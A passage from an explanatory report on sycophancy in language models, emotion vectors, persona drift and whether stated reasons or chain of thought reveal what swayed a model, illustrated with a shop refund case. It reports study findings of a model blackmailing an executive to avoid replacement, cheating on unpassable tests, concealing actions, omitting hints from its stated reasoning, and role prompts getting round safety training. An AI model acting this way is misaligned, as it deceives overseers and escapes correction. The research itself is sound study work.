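In these experiments, sycophancy can mean abandoning a correct answer, praising a bad poem, excusing bad behaviour or adopting a user's politics. If these behaviours have different causes, a model's score on one may be a poor guide to its scores on the others, and a remedy for one may not change the rest.

Jain and colleagues found such a difference within the same group of users. Besides asking for advice, they had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain political issues, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, access to the conversation did not make the explanations match better. They moved towards a student's views only when the model could work out what those views were, whereas the models could excuse a student's behaviour without knowing them.

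In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions in models' internal states for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. A model that stops flattering customers may therefore still give in to them.

Baez and colleagues divided sycophantic agreement further, into accepting a false claim and adopting a user's opinion. They trained classifiers to recognise one type from a model's internal state and tested them on the other. In Gemma 3 12B, a classifier trained on false claims had an AUC of 0.98 on false claims and 0.91 on opinions, so the two types looked similar. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same test gave 0.91 on false claims but 0.61 on opinions, where guessing would give 0.5. Sycophancy may therefore be one behaviour in some models and several in others.

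However, Baez and colleagues read the models' internal state at the end of each reply, so their classifiers may have detected the wording of a concession rather than what led the model to make it. Both models are also small.

Granting a forbidden refund may also differ from agreeing with a false statement, such as that the Earth is flat. A model can accept a customer's false claim about the purchase date and still refuse the refund, or it can correctly identify the request as late and pay anyway. These experiments make it plausible that training contributed to Claude's discounts in the office shop, but none of them gave a model a written rule against yielding and then measured whether it paid out.

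## What emotional text changes inside a model

A customer's tone can affect a reply only through the numbers, called activations, that the model computes while producing it. Researchers can read these numbers in open models, and developers can read them in their own models. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found *emotion vectors* in Claude Sonnet 4.5, activation vectors for concepts such as "desperate" or "calm", and used them to change what Claude did.

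### From 171 words to 171 vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude wrote short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its internal state over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The raw vector $v_e$ for emotion $e$ is the average over that emotion's stories minus the average across all emotions, much like the impatience vector that He and colleagues used.

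The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Other features unrelated to emotion could still affect the result. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore recorded the model's internal states on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ in which these states varied, enough to account for half of the variation. They then removed these directions from each emotion vector:

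$$v_e \leftarrow v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_e^\top p_k)\, p_k .$$

The reading for an emotion at any token is how far the model's state at that token points along $v_e$.

On a large collection of other documents, the emotion vectors activated most strongly on passages that fitted their emotion. The vectors also pushed the model towards related words, so the "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt". They also activated on messages that never named an emotion, such as one about an eviction notice after 18 months without work.

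The 171 vectors are arranged much like psychologists' maps of human emotions. The main direction runs from unpleasant to pleasant (*valence*), and another runs from calm to intense (*arousal*). The valence direction has held up well in other models. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.81 in Claude. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B before any assistant training, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models. Arousal is less stable. In the small models, its correlation peaked at about 0.2 with stories written by one model and above 0.4 with stories written by the other.

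Hollowell also checked where each vector's reading peaked in ordinary text. The surrounding passage usually fitted the emotion, but for 90 of the 171 vectors the peak fell on a numeral, punctuation mark, space or function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. A business monitoring its assistant for "desperation" should therefore look at whole passages rather than single spikes.

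### Changing only the dose

To test whether the vectors respond to meaning or just to emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message from a user who says they have taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading just before Claude's reply went up and the "calm" reading went down.

In another version, the user says they feel great and the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no systematic difference between 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg at the first digit of the dose. In the later layers, which had combined the number with the rest of the message, the reading for "terrified" was clearly higher for the larger dose.

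The user is equally cheerful at both doses, so the change in the reading comes from the dose rather than the tone. An assistant should respond this way to an overdose, but this sensitivity to facts makes the vectors harder to use in research on tone. A customer who calmly reports six duplicate charges might produce a stronger reading than one who swears about a late parcel. Measuring the effect of the swearing would require a control message with the same facts but no swearing.

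### The customer's emotion and the assistant's

The emotion a model represents just before it replies can differ from the emotion in the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which a suitable reply should differ in emotion from the user's message, including a complaint that Claude's last answer was a waste of time. They took emotion readings at the punctuation ending the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). At the colon, the reading for "loving" rose in all eight cases. Readings at the colon also predicted the emotional content of the reply better than those at the end of the user's message (0.87 against 0.59).

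Eight messages are a small sample, but the result suggests that in the refund case, the model's state just before the reply is more likely than its state on the customer's words to show whether the anger will affect the decision. A high reading for "angry" on the customer's words may only mean that the model has recognised the anger. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the Anthropic team also found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion.

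The vectors are *local*, meaning they reflect the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming words. When Claude writes a story, for example, the readings track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood in the model. But later tokens can attend to earlier ones, so an emotion can still have an effect later in the text. In one test, a user said their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, and both versions continued with the same sentences about an anniversary party. The later layers still differed over those shared sentences, and the "happy" reading differed sharply just before the reply.

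A customer's opening outburst can influence later replies in the same way, though its effect should weaken as the conversation grows and the outburst makes up less of the context. Unlike a shop worker, the model has no lingering mood outside the context, so if the software removes the outburst and every reply it influenced, no trace of it remains.

### Steering Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, 4,032 choices in all, and used the results to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Activities with higher readings on the "blissful" emotion vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those with higher readings on the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). Readings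 can only show that an emotion vector accompanies a behaviour, so the researchers used steering to test whether it causes the behaviour.

The researchers then steered Claude by adding an emotion vector as it read half of the activities, but not the others. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the ones whose readings had best predicted Claude's preferences also changed those preferences most.

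The added vector was half as large as the model's typical internal state. The experiment shows that an emotion vector can change the model's choice, but it does not show that a customer's message shifts the internal state nearly as much.

Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% when researchers steered it towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and in none when they steered it the other way. Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but strong steering made Claude expose the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

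Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" representation made Claude cheat more often on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, sometimes while writing calmly and methodically. This is closer to breaking an instruction, since the user wanted a working program. But the pressure came from repeated failures at the task, not from a user pleading or shouting.

### Sycophancy and harshness

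The sycophancy experiment is more relevant to a shop. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, which repeated part of the work on open models, vectors such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" promote sycophancy in Claude, and suppressing them makes it less sycophantic but harsher. If refund decisions work the same way, a shop that suppressed warmth to stop unwise concessions might make its assistant rude to customers. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that models trained to sound warm agree more with users' mistakes.

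The trade-off between sycophancy and harshness may not hold in every model. Steering towards "happy", "loving" and "proud" also raised sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, from starting rates of about 20% and 17% respectively. Steering away from these emotions produced some harshness in Qwen but none in Gemma.

*The Geometry of Yes* also tested whether a wish for approval explains the link. Steering towards "approval-seeking", "validation-seeking" and "people-pleasing" raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. These vectors overlap with the happy ones, and with the overlap removed, the approval vectors no longer raised sycophancy, while the happy vectors still did. The post concludes that the remaining approval component reverses the effect, but Qwen's rate at that setting was about 18%, barely below its starting rate. It is safer to conclude that approval-seeking, as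 these vectors capture it, adds little to sycophancy beyond its overlap with happiness.

In a second set of conversations, the user became mildly frustrated and repeated the false claim without new evidence. Qwen was more sycophantic in these conversations even without steering. The experiment did not include a calm user who repeated the claim, so the increase could come from the frustration, the repetition or the longer conversation.

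### From an emotional message to the word "can't"

Individual words may be one route by which emotion leads a model to concede. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered three small open models along the arousal direction. Higher arousal made the models refuse less and agree more with users' opinions, and lower arousal did the opposite. On one set of political questions, Llama 3.1 8B sided with the user 78% of the time without steering, 84% with higher arousal and 61% with lower arousal. Steering along random directions had hardly any effect.

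Sun and colleagues' explanation, *lexical mediation*, is based on the fact that refusals and acceptances begin with different words. "I can't" appeared in 77% of Llama's refusals and in none of its acceptances, which often opened with "Here" or "Yes". Inside the model, the words typical of refusal lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal end, so a push towards higher arousal makes them less likely. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words after the first token, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%, whereas freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

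In a real model, the lead of refusing over conceding from the refund example can be measured as the log-odds of refusal words against acceptance words. A fairly strong push towards higher arousal cut this lead by 5.63 on average. If every request had started with the same lead, the probability of opening with a refusal word would have dropped from 90% to roughly 3%. It dropped only to 65%, presumably because refusing had a large enough lead on many harmful requests to stay ahead after the push. A shop's refund rule may give refusing a much smaller lead.

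Sun and colleagues also placed negative emotional sentences before a request, without steering the model. These sentences moved the model's internal state towards lower valence and arousal, and the one that moved it furthest increased refusals by 30%. So an unhappy message can make a model less willing to comply, whereas the steering results suggest that an excited or furious one might make it more willing. Nobody tested whether blocking the internal shift would remove the extra refusals, so the shift may accompany them without causing them.

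In the same study, moderate emotional steering changed Llama's score on IFEval, a test of how well models follow explicit formatting instructions, by less than 2 points. Emotion therefore does not seem to make the model worse at following instructions in general. It may matter mainly when the model has to choose between yes and no.

### Emotion or situation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track the kind of situation the model is in rather than an emotion. People use desperate language to describe situations with few options left, so a vector built from stories about desperation will also pick up the lack of options. Steering with it would then work because it stands in for that situation. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the reading for "desperate" fell as soon as the model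 found a way forward, even by cheating. In other tests, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for an emotion ("paranoia") and a character trait ("perfectionist") both made the model more careful.

The Tylenol test fits either view, because a larger dose changes both the situation and the fear it would cause. The shop's model may be reacting to a customer's fury or to the prospect of losing the customer. If it is reacting to the possible loss, a calm threat to close the account would work as well as shouting. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had reported only other kinds of internal measurement for those episodes.

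Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, object to calling these states "functional emotions". Human fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, but they regard Claude's emotion vectors as learned concepts that influence the output like any other part of the context. They also write that nothing in the model narrows attention. The structure of the computation is fixed, but attention weights depend on the internal state, so an emotion vector could shift them, which would be worth measuring. The dispute matters less for a refund decision, since a learned concept of anger could change it just as well as an emotion could.

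A more important question is whether models use these vectors when nobody is steering them. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the emotion directions from two small Qwen models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did after equally large changes in random directions. On film reviews, the extra loss was only about 0.6 points and could have been chance. These models evidently have other ways of recognising sentiment, so a vector that steers a model strongly may contribute little to its ordinary behaviour.

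### Drifting away from the assistant's role

Emotional conversations can also change which character a model plays. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied this in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, using five different prompts per role. They then averaged the model's internal states over the replies in which it actually took on the role, and subtracted this from the average for its normal behaviour. They called the result the *Assistant Axis*.

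The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the assistant's end of this axis, while the ghost and bard roles lie near the other end. Steering the models away from the assistant's end made them more likely to claim a human name and life story.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant's end when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations with distressed users and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Qwen promised a lonely user that it would always be there and did not suggest talking to anyone else.

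The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. The model seems to respond to what users have just written more than it is gradually worn down by them, although what users write also depends on the conversation so far.

It is hard to tell how far this applies to customer service, because the therapy and coding conversations differed in subject as well as emotion, and there was no calm version of the therapy conversations. Practical questions and clearly limited tasks kept the models in their normal role, and even an angry demand for a refund is a limited task. A customer who talks at length about their debt and loneliness is closer to the conversations that caused drift.

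### Activation capping and its costs

Lu and colleagues could reduce the harm from drift with *activation capping*, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far. If $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, the method changes the internal state $h$ to

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h^\top v - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest position on the axis that the method allows. If $\tau$ is 10 and the state lies at 7, the method moves it up to 10. If the state lies at 12, nothing happens. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded replies, which is about where normal assistant replies lie on average, and applied the cap in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

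Some prompts use a role to get round a model's safety training. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies to them by nearly 60%, or by roughly half according to Anthropic's own summary, which means many would still work. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the lonely user, the capped model remained supportive but suggested contact with other people.

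With the best settings, capping did not lower overall scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose those settings partly by looking at the same tests, so the true effect on these abilities may be somewhat worse. Like V-Steer, capping requires access to the model's internal state, and nobody has shown that it works on the leading models of late 2026.

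A more basic problem for a shop is that the assistant's normal role may itself be too obliging. "Generous" was among the five traits closest to the default assistant in both Qwen and Llama. Anthropic suspected that Claude gave discounts in the office shop because it had been trained to be a helpful assistant. If so, holding it more firmly in that role would not have saved the shop any money. A more sceptical role might work better, since *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that steering two models towards critical characters made them less sycophantic.

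### Testing the whole chain

None of these studies tested whether a customer's tone can make a model break a written policy while also measuring the model's internal state. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's preferences, cheating and sycophancy, but not its obedience to a business's rule. The models in Lu and colleagues' drift conversations had no system prompt. Sun and colleagues traced the effect of emotional text through the internal state to refusals, but those refusals came from safety training. Singh and colleagues told their service agents to "always follow the policy" and had them deal with emotional customers, but recorded only what the agents did. The idea that tone leads a model to break a rule by changing its internal state is therefore still a hypothesis, although there is evidence for several of the steps.

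Researchers could test this directly by giving an assistant the rule "No refunds after 30 days" and a request on day 34, worded calmly, angrily or pleadingly but with the same facts. They would count the refunds and record the emotion readings just before each reply, then rerun the angry conversations with those readings held at their calm values. Suppose anger raises the refund rate from 12% to 38%. If holding the readings steady brings the rate back to about 12%, anger raises it by shifting the emotion vectors. If the rate stays near 38%, tone affects refunds in some other way. The researchers would also need to hold random directions steady, to check that interfering with the model doesn't change the rate by itself. To answer Peiris, they could add a customer who calmly threatens to close the account.

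## Whether a model's stated reasons show what swayed it

A shop that rents a closed model can't read the model's internal state, but it can ask the model to explain a decision. If a manager finds that the assistant refunded a jacket on day 34 and asks why, the assistant might reply that the customer's long loyalty justified an exception. That could be true, but the reply is weak evidence of what swayed the model.

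### An explanation is new text

The assistant writes a new explanation when the manager asks for one. Its context contains the rule, the complaint, the refund and the manager's question, but no record of how much the complaint reduced the probability of refusing relative to conceding. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces explanations by the same process as its decisions, without information about that process. The model can still write a convincing reason because its training text contains many reasons people give for making exceptions.

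If anger caused a refund, the assistant would have refused the same customer had they been calm, but that calm conversation never took place. At the invented refund rates of 12% for calm customers and 38% for angry ones, about 12 of every 38 refunds to angry customers would have happened without the anger. A single transcript doesn't show whether its refund is one of those 12.

People can also be wrong about what swayed them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

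*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the question in its title, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. Across 603 sessions, the model that described its bias most fluently was also the one whose answers were most affected by it. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but a model can evidently describe its bias fluently without having it under control.

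### Planting a hint

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence of what swayed the model than a later explanation, because it comes before the decision and can influence it. To test whether the reasoning includes what swayed the model, researchers plant a hint whose effect they can measure.

In one 2023 test, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but their reasoning did not mention the pattern.

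Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models with six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation can still omit what swayed the model.

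Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 exam questions. Each model answered first without a hint, then with a hint toward a wrong option that Young chose at random. Suppose a question asks which nerve a break in the middle of the upper arm bone is most likely to injure, and the model correctly answers the radial nerve. In the second run, a line before the question attributes a different answer, the ulnar nerve, to a Stanford professor. The run counts only if the model switches to the ulnar nerve, because then the hint has changed its answer. The model's reasoning acknowledges the hint if it relies on the professor's opinion, but not if it only describes how close the ulnar nerve runs to the bone at the elbow, even though the anatomy is right.

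The table covers the five hints that Young added as text. The last column gives the share of changed answers whose reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 judged to depend openly on the hint.

| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
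| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged social pressure least, which suggests that an assistant may not admit to giving in to a customer. But the ranking depends on how acknowledgement is judged. A second method, which mostly searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", put acknowledgement of the professor's hint at 97.3%, the highest of the five. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often without admitting that they relied on the opinion. An assistant could likewise note that a customer is furious, state that this doesn't affect the refund, and still be more generous because of it.

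Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young used more explicit hints and a more lenient judge, and the model may have changed in the meantime, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of a model.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for words that referred to the hint. The table shows results for eight of the 12 models.

| Model | Reasoning openly depends on hint (Claude's judgement) | Hint words in reasoning | Hint words in final reply |
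|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the replies. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. Brevity may explain some of the gap, since the prompt asked the models to select one answer and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a shop that keeps only the messages its customers saw has lost much of the evidence. Even the full reasoning may omit a problem. Geng and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned conflicts between the system prompt and the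 user.

### An incomplete account can still be accurate

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. They had small models answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ accounts would mention the hint. With a professor's hint and 16 accounts, that chance approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra attempts barely raised it when the hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks.

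The 90% is less reassuring than it looks because the manager usually has only one account to read. If each account had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 89%.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence a model's answer by changing its written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint. For example, a furious complaint might lead the assistant to write that an exception seems reasonable, and writing that might lead it to grant the refund. The stated reason would have contributed to the decision, but the manager would not learn from it that the customer's anger had prompted it.

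In other cases a model may decide on its answer before it reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports predicting a model's eventual answer from its internal state before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers steered that state, the answer changed, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer or drew conclusions that did not follow. Their reasoning was then partly a justification for a choice the researchers had imposed.

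### When the task requires written reasoning

A model's written reasoning should reveal more when the model needs it to do the task. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests this objection. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave three models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues that encoded the answers. A correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues were simple, and others took several steps to decipher. In 21,272 runs with clues the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

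This standard is looser than Young's. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model claims to have learned in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. The reasoning passes because it shows the calculation, even though the claim about the dream is false. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions they could usually answer. Some prompts included a hint to a wrong answer, which was either stated outright (a simple hint) or had to be calculated (a complex hint). GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answers without a hint. For complex hints, the excess was about 5 points for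 GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. This may be because the models couldn't work out complex hints silently, or because they were less willing to follow a wrong hint once they had to spell it out, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Models often mentioned hints that they could have used silently, so necessity doesn't fully explain why they did so. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that training has made mentioning hints a habit, which different training could undo.

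For a refund on day 34, written reasoning should therefore be better at exposing a miscounted date than at exposing the influence of anger. A model may need to write out the count from 1 March to 4 April, which would make a mistake visible. It can register that a customer is furious without writing anything, and Claude's emotion readings had already changed before the first word of its reply.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

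A model's explanations can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then tried to predict what each would decide about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

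$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}} .$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so it scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help human readers, depending on the test questions.

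Most of this benefit does not require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision, the score for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The score fell across five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations don't. But 5 to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

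*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's response where it made no sense, and Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added an activation vector for bread to the model's state before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude had evidently drawn on its earlier internal state, so a model asked about a refund in the same conversation has access to more than the transcript. In another test, though, Claude noticed and named an added concept only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm.

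Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such tests show a model monitoring its own state. They tested four open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they detected something unusual without identifying its source. These weren't the Claude models that Lindsey tested. Still, a model has to identify what caused a refund to explain it, and detecting that something is odd would not be enough.

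Training may make models' stated reasons more accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, and some learned to report those preferences accurately without any training in reporting. But none of these studies tested whether a model can report how much a customer's tone affected a refund.

### Rerunning the conversation

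The shop can measure the effect of tone without asking the model for its reasons. It takes the conversation that led to the refund, writes a calm version with the same facts and demand, and runs both many times with the same model, settings and system prompt. It then counts the refunds paid in each version. In the calm version, the model should write the assistant's earlier replies afresh, because an original reply might apologise for making the customer angry, which would bring the anger back.

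Suppose the assistant grants 12 refunds in 100 calm runs and 20 in 100 angry ones. The difference is 8 percentage points, and an approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is

$$0.20 - 0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} \approx 0.08 \pm 0.10 .$$

The interval runs from −2 to +18 points. It includes zero, so the shop can't conclude that anger raised the refund rate or rule out a large effect. With 400 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would be about 3 to 13 points. If the true rates are 12% and 20%, the shop needs roughly 330 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

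As with the exam questions, running one conversation many times reveals little about others. To learn how the assistant treats angry customers in general, the shop should take many different complaints and write a calm and an angry version of each. The informative pairs are those in which the two versions get different decisions. Suppose that 100 complaints, run once in each version, again produce 12 calm and 20 angry refunds. *McNemar's test* compares the number of complaints refunded only when angry with the number refunded only when calm. If these counts are 9 and 1, the p-value is 0.02. If they are 18 and 10, the p-value is 0.18, although the total refunds for each version are the same.

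*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to up to 2,500 loan applications. A language model rewrote each application to change one feature, such as how formal it sounded. Formal wording raised approvals by 3.3 points in Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points in Gemma 3 27B, although the models seldom gave it as a reason. In a pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 described the same level of debt as a serious obstacle in one and as acceptable in the other. Each explanation looks sensible by itself, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared. However, rewriting an application can change more than the intended feature, and the researchers' automatic check for this was imperfect.

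The assistant's own explanation can help the shop decide what to vary. If the assistant attributes the refund to the customer's long loyalty, the shop can rerun the conversation with only the loyalty removed, and again with only the anger removed. If refunds fall only when the anger is removed, the assistant gave the wrong reason.
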